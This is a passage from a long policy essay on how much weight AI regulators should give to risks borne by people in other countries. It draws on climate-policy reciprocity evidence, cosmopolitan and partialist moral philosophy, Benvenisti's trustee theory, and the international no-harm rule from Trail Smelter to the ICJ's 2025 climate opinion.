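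The same disagreement would probably arise over AI. A country with no leading developers would bear little of the direct cost of a strict safety rule, so it might want a stricter rule than the global harm justifies. The United States and China would bear most of the cost and might want a weaker rule.

### Whether other countries followed the United States

Howard and Schwartz argue that the American choice of a global figure influenced others. Canada had long followed the US estimates, and in 2016 Canada and Mexico agreed to align their methods with those of the US. The International Monetary Fund also used a value based on the US figures in its policy reviews, which may have affected the countries that borrow from it.

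Those are real cases of following the United States, but there are few of them. Howard and Schwartz say that Sweden, Germany, Britain, Norway and the European Union developed or adopted their values independently. Sweden and Germany used figures of about $167 a ton for 2030, more than three times the American figure. A government may therefore choose a global value without American persuasion. If these governments would have done so anyway, the United States gained nothing from them by choosing one itself.

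Howard and Schwartz accept that economists don't agree on which game best describes climate negotiations. They put some weight on experiments in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players often turn down offers below about 20%, even though refusing costs them money. If a government asks others to protect its people while ignoring theirs, they might likewise refuse, which a model of pure self-interest wouldn't predict.

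*Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, tries to measure the response. The ratio is the number of tons of emissions that other countries pledged to cut under the 2015 Paris Agreement for every ton that the United States pledged to cut. Rhodium used the International Energy Agency's 2014 forecast of emissions under existing policies to estimate what would happen without the agreement. It counted the difference between that forecast and a country's pledge as the promised cut.

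Rhodium began with 71 countries that produced about 90% of global emissions. It removed pledges that depended on foreign support, pledges it couldn't quantify and nine that required no cut below the forecast, which left 51 countries. The United States pledged to cut between 6.2 and 7.6 billion tons from 2015 to 2030, and the other countries pledged to cut between 42 and 46.2 billion, or 6.1 to 6.8 tons for each ton the United States pledged.

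If American action had caused all those foreign cuts, each ton cut in the United States would spare Americans the damage from that ton and from another 6.1 to 6.8 tons abroad. At the first Trump administration's domestic value of $8.52 a ton, Americans would gain $60 to $67 for each ton cut at home. The global value at the time was about $62 a ton. On these numbers, a government that cared only about Americans should have used a value very close to the global one.

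Rhodium divided one set of pledges by another, which doesn't show why any country made its pledge. By the same method, China could claim credit for the American pledge and everyone else's, and Denmark would appear far more influential than China or the United States because its own pledge is so small.

The history of climate pledges doesn't settle the matter. The United States and China announced their targets together in November 2014 after nine months of negotiation, which looks like a real bargain. By the time the Paris conference opened a year later, 151 countries had announced targets. But countries had already agreed in 2013 to submit pledges before Paris, so many of the others would presumably have made one anyway. The European Union and China were among the first large emitters to update their pledges in the round that began in 2020, before President Biden took office and while US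 agencies were still using domestic values.

Two Rhodium researchers later revised the estimate with Greenstone in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone 2023), using a different forecast and the single year 2030. They found a ratio of 3.9 for the original pledges and 2.5 to 3.0 for the updated ones. At 3.9, the $8.52 domestic value rises to about $42, roughly two-thirds of the global figure. Their ratio for 2050 is higher, at 7.0 to 10.8, partly because the American share of emissions will have fallen. A true measure of American influence would probably not grow for that reason. Houser and colleagues say their estimates "cannot be considered causal".

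Critics estimate a much smaller response from other countries. In *Are other countries reciprocating U.S. climate promises?*, R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, examined the commitments that followed Biden's stronger target and calculated that the American pledge alone accounted for 71% of the additional cuts promised for 2030. Fraas and colleagues object to counting pledges at all, since most countries are missing their Paris targets. They would credit the United States only with foreign cuts that a binding agreement requires. Houser and colleagues reply that actual emissions would be a worse test, because unexpected changes in technology and growth also affect them.

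Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, offers a different explanation for why countries act together. He finds that their climate efforts tend to rise and fall together, and explains this with a model in which governments learn from each other's policies whether a green transition is likely to succeed and be worthwhile. If he is right, a country that goes first can still influence others by showing that a policy works, but counting foreigners' losses in its own calculations would add nothing to that effect.

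A few governments did copy the American method on climate, so reciprocity is possible. But the climate record doesn't show that the response was large enough for self-interest alone to justify using full global values.

### How far the argument carries over to AI

Reciprocity works best when each side can tell what the other has done. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel use and satellite data. They can also read its AI safety rules, but they have a harder time finding out whether a developer ran the required tests honestly or what a data centre is computing. A company can also train a powerful model and use it internally without announcing it. If B can secretly ignore its own rule, A can't reliably punish it by withdrawing cooperation, and Kotchen's result for repeated play no longer applies directly.

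Rivalry is also more intense. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments compete by using AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies try to capture the process. He expects some pressure for groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, and some pressure towards isolation. A government might also believe that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting military or economic advantage. It would then have less reason to fear losing other countries' cooperation later, because it might expect not to need it.

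On the other hand, the United States and China build most of the leading models, so an agreement between those two governments could cover much of the risk, whereas the Paris climate agreement needed nearly two hundred. Some AI accidents would also greatly harm the country that caused them, while most of the damage from American emissions falls on other countries.

The history of environmental treaties suggests that national self-interest matters. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the United States enthusiastically supported the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals because a purely domestic analysis favoured it. Similar analyses of greenhouse gases came out very differently, and it opposed the Kyoto Protocol. If the safety rule in the two-country example prevented $7 billion of harm at home instead of $4 billion, each country would adopt it whatever the other did,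 and the dilemma would disappear. A government that fears losing control of its own AI systems may need little persuasion to take precautions that also protect foreigners.

The two governments' statements and actions give some support to both readings. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each had reason to avoid an accidental war even if he did not care about the other's citizens. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI, but the United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. In January 2026, amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect, committing the state to monitor AI risks and strengthen safety supervision as well as to support AI development.

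None of this is reciprocity in Kotchen's sense, because neither government made a costly rule conditional on the other's. China's law is evidence against the assumption that China will take precautions only if the United States offers something in return. But if China would have acted anyway, an American regulator can't claim that its own restraint led China to act.

### Whether caution hands the lead to less careful developers

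The most common objection to going first is that a rival will take advantage. If American rules slow American companies, Chinese companies may catch up, and their models may be less safe. Americans would then lose business and perhaps military strength, and people everywhere might face more risk. Officials in many countries find this persuasive, and the White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

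The objection raises the chance of B following that A needs before it adopts the rule first. In the original table, A gains $2 billion if both adopt the rule and loses $2 billion if it adopts the rule alone, so it needs a better than even chance that B will follow. Suppose that falling behind costs A another $6 billion. A now loses $8 billion if it acts alone, while its gain from acting together is still $2 billion, so it should go first only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that B will follow. Few regulators could claim that much confidence, because the evidence from climate policy leaves the size of the response so uncertain.

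How seriously to take the concern about losing a lead in AI depends on what the rule requires. A ban on training larger models could eliminate a country's lead, but a few weeks of testing before release would probably reduce it much less, especially if the country's developers were many months ahead. Some precautions protect the lead. If a developer secures its model's weights against theft, foreign rivals can't copy them, and foreigners are also safer from criminals who might have used them. A regulator would have good reason to require that security even without any promise from China.

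The objection also tends to assume that the country will keep any lead it gains by moving faster. Rivals can learn from published research and from using the leader's products, so they may speed up too. The leader's haste also pressures them to drop their own precautions. Officials in Beijing can raise the same objection about American companies. If each government treats the other as the less careful one, neither will find a good time to slow down.

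A regulator can reduce the competitive disadvantage of going first by applying the rule to every company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based. Domestic developers then face no disadvantage at home, although they may still face one in other markets. The regulator can also make its strictest requirements conditional on what other countries do, but those requirements then protect foreigners only while their governments, or the governments of rival developers, meet the conditions.

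The case from self-interest is seriously limited because some countries have little to offer in return for protection. Harvard Law School's *The social cost of carbon*, a report of a talk by Sunstein, quotes him proposing to use the global figure "in order to protect the American people". That works for climate partly because almost every country has emissions to cut, but very few have leading AI developers to restrain. China can offer the United States safer Chinese models in return for safer American ones. Kenya or Bolivia cannot, though either might trade market access or support in a negotiation. A regulator guided only by reciprocity would protect foreigners according to what their governments could do for its own residents, so the people with the least power over AI would usually get the least protection.

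## The case for giving foreigners equal weight

Cosmopolitans hold that every person has the same moral claim on others, whatever their nationality. For a regulator, that means setting w, the weight given to risks borne by foreigners, at 1. A death in Kenya then counts as much as a death in California, even though Kenya has no leading AI developers to restrain in return. The arguments for this view come mostly from writing about famine and climate change.

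### Singer on distance

The best-known argument dates from the refugee crisis in East Bengal in 1971, when civil war, a cyclone and poverty had left at least nine million people destitute. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, starts from two premises:

- Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
- Anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.

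Peter Singer argues that people ought to prevent bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even though it means muddy clothes. The principle applies wherever the child is, so Singer concludes that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or how many other people could help. He also offers a weaker version, which requires people to prevent only very bad things, and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

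Singer applied the argument to governments too. Britain had given £14.75 million to the refugees and expected to spend £440 million on developing Concorde. He inferred that the government valued a supersonic airliner about thirty times as highly as nine million lives. He accepted that people may know better how to help those nearby, but thought that modern communications and relief organisations had largely removed that advantage. With AI, the distant government is often better placed to help, because the developer's home regulator can learn more about a model than officials in the victims' country can.

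The weaker version of Singer's principle is enough for many AI risks. If a few days of testing would prevent a mass poisoning abroad, a regulator could require the testing without sacrificing much, and even Nagel's limited duty of rescue would support that requirement. The stronger version matters when a precaution requires residents to give up something important, such as early access to a model that finds new drugs.

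Three decades later, in *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance itself. His critics argued instead that people have special duties to their families, friends and fellow citizens. They can accept both of his premises and still reject his conclusion, because he counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a comparable sacrifice. If neglecting compatriots is wrong in itself, the second premise does not require anyone to neglect them to help a stranger.

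Singer therefore needs a separate argument against national duties. He proposes accepting a special duty only if there is a good impartial reason for it. Parents' duties to their children pass this test because most parents can't help favouring their own children, and the children are better off for it. When radical kibbutzim in Israel raised children communally, mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss them. Favouring one's own race once seemed just as natural to many people, but it fails the test because it has led to terrible crimes and societies have shown that they can reduce it. Strong feelings don't justify racial preference, so Singer thinks they can't justify national preference either.

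Goodin's lifeguard argument is meant to justify national duties impartially, but it fails where nobody else can protect the victims. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, denies that these duties need an impartial justification. He bases special duties on attachments that are valuable in themselves, and he thinks national communities qualify. Friends owe each other something whether or not their friendship benefits the world, and on his view the same is true of compatriots.

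Other philosophers accept special duties but limit them. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, argues that only loving relationships create such duties, which would seem to exclude millions of compatriots who have never met. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that a relationship gives people reason to favour only the interests that belong to it. A colleague's athletic ambitions, for example, are no reason to break an important promise to someone else. Public safety probably belongs to the relationship between fellow citizens, but it is less obvious that citizenship gives officials a reason to put a domestic company's sales ahead of lives abroad.

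### Rights that cross borders

The British political philosopher Simon Caney argues in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Rights, and Global Climate Change* (2006) that climate change is unjust because it damages fundamental human interests and leaves many people's rights unprotected. He concludes that those who contribute to it through high emissions violate human rights.

The argument assumes that some interests are important enough to give people rights, that people have these rights as human beings rather than as citizens, and that activity in one country can threaten those rights in another. Someone who believes in special duties to compatriots can accept all of this. Miller and Nagel recognise basic rights that everyone has. They disagree with cosmopolitans about interests beyond those rights, such as a fair share of the income that AI produces.

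Caney's position also differs from equal weighting. In *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds*, Caney prefers a human rights approach to cost-benefit analysis. Even with w at 1, a large enough commercial gain can outweigh any number of deaths in cost-benefit analysis, at home or abroad. If rights set a minimum that everyone is due, a regulator can't make up for those deaths with small gains to many other people. Caney's approach is therefore stricter than equal weighting about serious harm, but it gives less guidance on minor losses.

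Rights give less guidance when any choice will leave someone's basic interests unprotected. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* (Knight, 2016) makes this objection and proposes weighing total welfare, the needs of the worst off and inequalities due to bad luck. AI raises the same difficulty, since delaying a medical model might prevent its misuse as a weapon but also lead to the deaths of patients it would have diagnosed. A regulator would have to compare how many people each choice puts at risk, how probable the harms are and perhaps how badly off each group already is.

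### Everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Caney, writing for SciDev.Net, lists who should take part as one of the ethical questions that climate policy raises. The case for applying the principle abroad starts from a common justification of democracy, that people should have some control over decisions they have to live with. Allowing the release of a dangerous model can affect people in Nairobi as much as people in San Francisco.

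Nagel would reply that people have a claim to equal weight because the state commands them and acts in their name, not because its decisions affect them. That explains why residents vote and foreigners don't, but not why officials may ignore a risk of death that they let someone impose on a person with no vote.

The principle is unworkable for AI if taken literally, because officials can't identify everyone a decision will affect before they make it, and a widely used model might affect almost everyone. A more modest version requires officials to consider the interests of people who can't vote. That rules out w = 0 but doesn't establish that w should be 1. It may also support weighing people's claims by how much they have at stake, so that a foreigner who could die has a stronger claim than a resident who would pay slightly more for a subscription.

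### Equal worth and equal weight

Most critics of equal weighting accept that all human lives have equal moral worth, but deny that an official, who acts for a particular public, must therefore give every life equal weight. Cosmopolitans need the further premise that officials should decide as though they acted for everyone, which defenders of national duties reject.

Some positions give foreigners a weight between 0 and 1. Bazargan-Forward (2018), in *Weighing Lives in War*, argues that a state fighting a just war may partly discount the lives of enemy civilians, because its own civilians have entrusted their right of self-defence to its military. This reason doesn't easily apply to a regulator, which isn't defending residents against the foreigners whom a commercial model puts at risk. Ferguson and Caplan (2021) deny that duties to citizens always outweigh duties to others, and regard how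 much partiality is acceptable as one of the hardest questions.

American practice offers little guidance. In *Valuing Foreign Lives* (2014), the legal scholars Arden Rowell and Lesley Wexler looked for principles in how US officials trade domestic resources against deaths abroad. According to Rowell's later summary, most domestic regulation valued foreign lives at zero, the armed forces treated foreign fighters wounded in US operations as equal to Americans, and disaster aid and court damages fell in between. Rowell and Wexler found no principle that explained the differences.

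### Three ways to value a life abroad

A regulator that accepts equal weighting must still decide what dollar value to put on preventing a foreign death. Suppose a security rule for AI developers would cost $400 million. It would prevent 20 expected deaths at home and 200 in a country where the average income is one-twentieth as high. The regulator values each death prevented at home at $10 million, so the domestic benefit is $200 million and the rule fails a cost-benefit test if foreigners don't count.

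One method values every life at $10 million. A second scales that figure to national income, which gives $500,000 for each death abroad. The third, which Rowell and Wexler propose as a default, uses what the country's own residents would be willing to pay to protect foreign lives.

The third method has no settled figure, but the legal scholar David Dana discusses two possible ratios in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2010). Some economists have estimated from foreign aid spending that American taxpayers value a foreign life at one-eighth of an American one. The most pessimistic reading of Dana's own surveys gives one-fiftieth.

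| Method | Value per death abroad | Benefit abroad | Total benefit | Adopt at a cost of $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners left out | $0 | $0 | $200 million | No |
| Same value for every life | $10 million | $2 billion | $2.2 billion | Yes |
| Scaled to national income | $500,000 | $100 million | $300 million | No |
| Residents' willingness to pay, at one-eighth | $1.25 million | $250 million | $450 million | Yes |
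| Residents' willingness to pay, at one-fiftieth | $200,000 | $40 million | $240 million | No |

The value assigned to a death abroad varies by a factor of 50, so a regulator could say it counts foreigners and still make almost the same decisions as before.

Valuing foreign and domestic lives equally would extend abroad what agencies already do at home. Most US agencies assign the same dollar value to the lives of rich and poor Americans, although that value varies by agency. In *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives*, the legal scholar Jonathan Masur found that it ranged from $6.3 million to $7.8 million in 2015.

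One objection is that the people being protected might prefer cash. The rule in the example costs $200 million after subtracting the domestic benefit. If the income-scaled figure is right, the foreigners at risk would pay only about $100 million for the protection. Giving them $150 million in cash instead would then leave them better off and save the rich country $50 million. But an AI regulator has no power to send them cash, and if it drops the rule, they will probably get nothing.

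Scaling the value of a life to national income relies on the choices people make with their own money. This method makes most sense when the people being protected also pay, because forcing a poor country to spend as much on safety as a rich one would leave it less for food and clinics. In the example, though, developers in the rich country pay. The method then treats one resident's life as worth 20 foreign lives because the foreigners are poor, although agencies don't place a lower value on the lives of their own poorer residents. *Are All Lives Equal* (2022) objects that such frameworks would let hundreds of poor people die to save one rich person.

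The result also depends on how quickly the value of preventing a death falls with income. Economists measure this with an elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, halving income halves the value, and at a higher elasticity the value falls faster. Analysts have commonly assumed 1 or, for developing countries, 1.2. *Building a set of internationally comparable value of statistical life studies* compared survey estimates from several countries and found elasticities of 0.88 to 0.95 for the lower-income ones. In the example, preventing a death abroad would be valued at about $275,000 with an elasticity of 1.2, and at between about $580,000 and $720,000 with the survey-based elasticities.

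A regulator could avoid part of this problem by counting health instead of money. Broome explains in *How to value a person's life* (2022) that health economists developed the quality-adjusted life year, which combines the length and quality of life, to compare medical treatments. With this measure, a year of good health can count the same in any country, but the regulator still has to decide how much to spend on each year.

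Dana points out that residents themselves lose something when people abroad die or a city like Venice floods. They would pay to prevent these harms, as they pay for other things they value, but American cost-benefit analysis has treated their loss as zero. A regulator that counts only its own residents (w = 0) should still include that loss in H.

Dana tested this with two online surveys. In one, 406 people read about a city where several thousand residents would probably die in a heat wave unless a charity raised enough money to move them. Different versions placed the city in the United States, Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America. The other survey asked 274 people about saving a historic city from a flood. In every version, at least 65% of people offered a dollar or more. Average offers were highest for the American city in both surveys, but most of the differences were small.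 In the heat wave survey, only the gap between the American and Latin American cities was statistically significant.

Dana concludes that Americans value foreign lives equally or nearly so, but the surveys support only the weaker conclusion that the value isn't zero. Only about 80 people saw each version of the heat wave question, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Nobody had to pay, and the answers came in broad bands, so the same data are also compatible with a ratio of 50 to 1. The table multiplies the $10 million figure, which comes from what people pay for their own safety, by the surveys' ratio between gifts to strangers at home and gifts to strangers abroad, so the result is only a rough approximation.

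The deeper worry is that this method makes foreigners' protection depend on how much residents like them and know about them. Respondents, almost 90% of whom were white, offered more for European cities than for those in Africa, Asia or Latin America, though not every gap was statistically significant. Dana recognises the danger of building racial preferences into policy, but replies that the existing practice of valuing every foreign life at zero isn't obviously better. Ignorance matters too, and he cites a 2001 report that Americans overestimated the share of the federal budget spent on foreign aid by a factor of 20 or more.

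This method gives no weight to a death abroad that no resident would pay to prevent. Rowell and Wexler's proposal is therefore hard to describe as equal weighting, even if a generous public might sometimes produce a similar result. A regulator that does give foreigners' losses full weight may instead count some of the same harm twice if it also adds residents' sympathy.

### Other governments have a say

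Masur doubts that any consistent value for foreign lives would work, even for an agency that wanted only to maximise human welfare worldwide. One country can achieve little alone on a problem like climate change, so the best American rule is the one most likely to get other countries to act. That might mean acting as though Chinese and Indian lives were worth nothing, so that China and India see they must protect their own people. It might equally mean treating those lives as equal to American ones to show good faith. The best valuation will vary from country to country, and the United States may sometimes do better to keep it secret.

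This is a good objection to using a fixed figure in every negotiation, but not to equal weighting as a goal. Masur's hypothetical agency gives every life the same value, and adopts a lower number only as a bargaining position when it expects that to save more people. Some AI precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, also work without a response from other countries.

Masur himself expects foreign governments to assume that an undisclosed valuation is low. Rowell accepts that secrecy may sometimes help but replies that officials who decide case by case, without any system, are unlikely to keep valuations secret only when that is useful. But publishing valuations may not help weaker states much. Ramji-Nogales, in *Valuing Immigrant Lives*, doubts that Honduras could change American policy even if it knew exactly how the United States valued Honduran lives.

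### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Equal weighting treats a death the same whether the state helped to cause it or failed to prevent it. The philosopher Colleen Murphy objects that causing a death is morally different from failing to prevent one. According to Rowell and Wexler's summary, she also asks whether willingness to pay reflects the different duties that people owe one another. A regulator that approves a dangerous domestic model seems more responsible for the resulting deaths abroad than one that declines to help another country test a model built there, even if the same number of people die.

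Singer's second premise doesn't require anyone to do something wrong in itself, so a person who accepts it can still regard causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. Woollard and Howard-Snyder (2002) explain in *Doing vs. allowing harm* that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think causing harm is no worse than allowing it, while almost all their opponents disagree. They describe two cases that the philosopher James Rachels used against the distinction. In one, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith. But Jones wanted the boy dead, which may explain the judgement, and an official who doesn't fund safety tests abroad normally has no such wish.

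Cosmopolitans can also reply without rejecting Murphy's distinction. A regulator could give more weight to harm its own country causes than to harm it fails to prevent, and apply that rule to residents and foreigners alike. The distinction would then limit what the regulator owes people abroad, but it wouldn't justify discounting a death because the victim was foreign.

### Spending residents' money on strangers

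The democratic objection is that officials have no right to spend residents' money on foreigners unless residents have agreed. Rowell and Wexler's method partly answers this objection by limiting the spending to what residents would willingly pay. At one-eighth, that amount would be $250 million in the example, enough to justify the rule. But residents who answer a survey haven't voted for the spending, and those who give generous answers may still object when prices rise.

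Singer's argument applies to voters as well as officials. In 1971 he complained that people hadn't written to their members of parliament to demand more aid for Bengal. If citizens have a duty to foreigners, they should elect a legislature that tells the regulator to carry it out.

The objection also assumes that protecting foreigners is a gift. Famine relief is a gift, but a developer that pays to make its own product safe is reducing a risk that it would otherwise impose on other people. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, finds considerable appeal in the principle that polluters should pay, though he argues that it can't settle every question about who should bear the burden. Residents may pay part of the cost of safety through higher prices. They can also vote to accept a risk to themselves in return for cheaper or better AI, but they can't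 consent on behalf of people abroad.

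## The case for a duty not to cause serious harm abroad

A state can favour its own residents when it hands out benefits and still owe people abroad protection from serious danger. On this view, a government may buy a diagnostic model for its own hospitals and offer nothing to Kenya, but it must not disregard the Kenyans who could die when it decides whether to let a developer release a model that helps people make a pathogen.

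Goodin, Miller and Nagel all accept something close to this limit, so a person can accept it and still believe in strong duties to compatriots. Accepting it does require thinking that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The limit applies only to serious harm, so a regulator may still ignore a foreigner's lost income or wasted subscription.

A policy that benefits residents can also endanger foreigners. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use, and the home government fixes it in domestic hospitals first. Attackers can often work out a flaw by studying the fix, so foreign hospitals may now face more danger than before.

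### Governments as trustees

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti has developed the best-known theory of what governments owe to foreigners affected by their decisions. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) argues that sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate cut off by rivers or deserts, but is now more like owning a small flat in a tower block with two hundred other families.

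Benvenisti (2013, *AJIL Symposium*) gives three reasons why governments should act as trustees for humanity as well as for their own people. First, people cannot control their own lives if foreign governments make many of the decisions that shape them. Second, everyone has equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state has to explain why it alone may use part of it.

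He derives a deliberately minimal set of duties:

- Governments must take foreigners' interests into account when they make and carry out policy.
- They must give the people affected a voice in the decision.
- They must accommodate foreigners' interests when this costs the state nothing, and may have to accept some cost in a catastrophe.

The duty to give reasons follows from the argument about equal worth. Benvenisti adds in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015) that people have no grounds for simply trusting their trustees, who must therefore show that they have served the people they act for.

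These duties apply to legislatures, agencies and courts, whether or not other states reciprocate, and they allow states to give their own citizens priority. An AI agency would have to ask what a model could do abroad, hear evidence from people there and explain why it had accepted the remaining risk. If two safeguards cost the same but only one protected foreigners as well as citizens, the agency would have to choose that one. The duty to accept "some cost" in a catastrophe matters most for AI but is also the vaguest, since the phrase could mean a week's delay or billions of dollars.

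McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, objects that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth, which makes it hard to see why the idea should lead to a duty covering every government decision. A narrower duty to respect human rights would seem to fit it better. He also finds no historical evidence that humanity ever collectively assigned territory to states. He would rather base such duties on self-interest, treaty promises or membership of a shared community. His criticisms count against the breadth of Benvenisti's theory, but a regulator could accept them all and still have a duty to avoid endangering lives abroad.

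He also worries about paternalism, because powerful states have often claimed to act for the good of others. Benvenisti concedes that they have. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, one of his sources, used similar ideas to defend European settlement of other peoples' land, and the powers that divided Africa at Berlin in 1885 professed concern for Africans' well-being. Benvenisti replies that the duties he proposes give foreigners a say in a powerful state's decisions but give that state no right to intervene in theirs. An American agency could ask Kenyan officials about a model's dangers without deciding for them what was good for Kenya.

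It is less certain how much such a duty would change in practice. Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013) discusses an "international impact statement", modelled on environmental impact statements, and describes the US government as very unlikely to adopt it. But it argues that foreign companies, governments and campaign groups already make themselves heard there through lobbying. Lobbying is a poor substitute for a duty to consult about AI risk, because foreign companies that lobby on AI may mostly want access to American models and chips, and patients at a hospital in Malawi have no lobbyist.

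### How the no-harm rule developed

International law contains a narrower and much older duty. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the official text of the Court's opinion on climate change, this duty was first recognised in the Trail Smelter arbitration. Sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada had agreed to pay $350,000 for earlier damage. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 and, in 1941, set limits on the smelter's emissions.

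The 1941 Trail Smelter decision held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. It made a government responsible for a private company's pollution, but it covered only fumes and required strong proof of injury.

The Corfu Channel case extended the principle beyond pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines. The Court reasoned that Albania watched the channel too closely for anyone to have laid them without its knowledge, and that it had failed to warn approaching ships. The Court said every state has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for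 acts that violate other states' rights. For AI, the nearest parallel would be a government that knew criminals were using a domestic company's model to attack foreign hospitals and neither stopped them nor warned anyone.

In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained to the ICJ that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and negotiate with Argentina properly before giving permission, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. It treated the finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the one operating mill stayed open. The judgment's lasting contribution was to spell out the standard of care, which requires a state to enforce its rules with vigilance as well as adopt them, and to assess the environmental impact of projects that may seriously affect a neighbour.

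The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had already set out such duties in 2001 in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts and lawyers use them as a guide. The articles require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risk and notify the states likely to be harmed. The state must then wait up to six months for a reply, which is longer than leading AI developers often wait between model releases. If consultation fails, it may go ahead with the activity, but it must still take the other state's interests into account.

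The Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits the AI risks that worry people most. But its articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase it chose to exclude the effects of measures such as monetary policy. An epidemic or a power grid failure is physical, but an AI model may contribute to one indirectly, through software and a criminal's decision. Fraud and disinformation would be even harder to bring under the articles.

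### The climate opinion of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously held that the no-harm rule applies to global environmental problems, including harm to which many states and companies contribute. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covered only direct harm across a border and that climate change was too diffuse. The Court also held that the duty arises from a risk of significant harm, and that states must take more care as the probability and seriousness of the harm increase.

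In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), Jutta Brunnée, a Canadian international lawyer, explains why that last point matters. Pulp Mills and a 2015 case about a Costa Rican road had suggested that a state broke the rule only if harm followed. The Court has now made clear that a state can break it by failing to take precautions, even if no harm results. Another state needs to prove harm only if it wants compensation. A rule that applied only after harm occurred would be almost useless against a risk that might materialise once, with enormous losses.

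The Court also held that states owe these obligations to all other states, so a country can complain without having suffered injury itself. Brunnée reads this holding as covering every part of the duty to prevent environmental harm, including the duty to assess risks. If courts extended the same reasoning to AI, Kenya could object to another country's failure to test a dangerous model, even if no Kenyan had yet been harmed.

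The Court's advisory opinion gives only limited support for such a duty in AI regulation, because it does not bind states and deals with the environment throughout. The Court used the phrase "trustees of humanity" to describe what people alive today owe to future generations. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, calls the overlap with his theory striking and argues that the opinion supports it by rejecting a purely domestic idea of what states are responsible for. The Court's reasoning on harm supports his theory better than the phrase does, because that reasoning concerns people in other countries.

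### What due diligence requires

Due diligence means making a reasonable effort, so a state that does this has not broken the rule even if harm occurs. In its climate opinion, the ICJ set out what this effort involves for environmental harm. For AI, the effort would begin with an assessment. A government would have developers test a powerful model before release, including for dangers abroad, such as safeguards that fail in languages few of the developer's staff speak. Each state can decide what an assessment contains, but it cannot plead ignorance of a risk it could have investigated, because the Court expects states to seek out the scientific information they need.

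A state must sometimes also notify and consult other states. The Court limited this duty to planned activities that create a risk of significant harm, where consultation is needed to work out the right precautions. Uruguay knew which neighbour to tell about its mills, but a model that spreads worldwide could affect every country. Telling them all about a weakness in the model could also help attackers. The 2001 articles let a state withhold information that is vital to national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares what it can. A government that wanted to say little about its leading AI systems could rely heavily on that exception.

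Private companies build most of the leading models, so the duty to regulate them matters more than it did in some of the older cases. According to the United Nations text, when states disclaimed responsibility for private emissions, the Court answered that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, and that nobody has to show the company acted on the state's behalf. By this reasoning, the US government could not defend itself by pointing out that a private developer had released the model. A safety law would not be enough either if the authorities never enforced it.

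How much care a state must take depends on what it can do. The Court expects more of rich states with capable institutions than of poor ones, but it expects all states to use readily available technology that reduces a risk, taking its cost into account. International standards help define reasonable care even when they are not binding. If most governments came to expect developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, a capable state that did not require such tests would struggle to show due diligence.

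For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent", and a contributor to Verfassungsblog concludes that it restricts states' discretion. The Court applied that standard partly because it regarded the climate risk as indisputable. Not every AI risk is indisputable, so a court might allow states more discretion over AI.

### Whether the rule reaches AI

International courts do not appear to have applied the no-harm rule to AI. The closest debate concerns cyberattacks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow wrongful acts from their territory using information technology. France and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal duty. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish a specific rule of that kind. The same disagreement would apply to a cyberattack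 carried out with an AI model.

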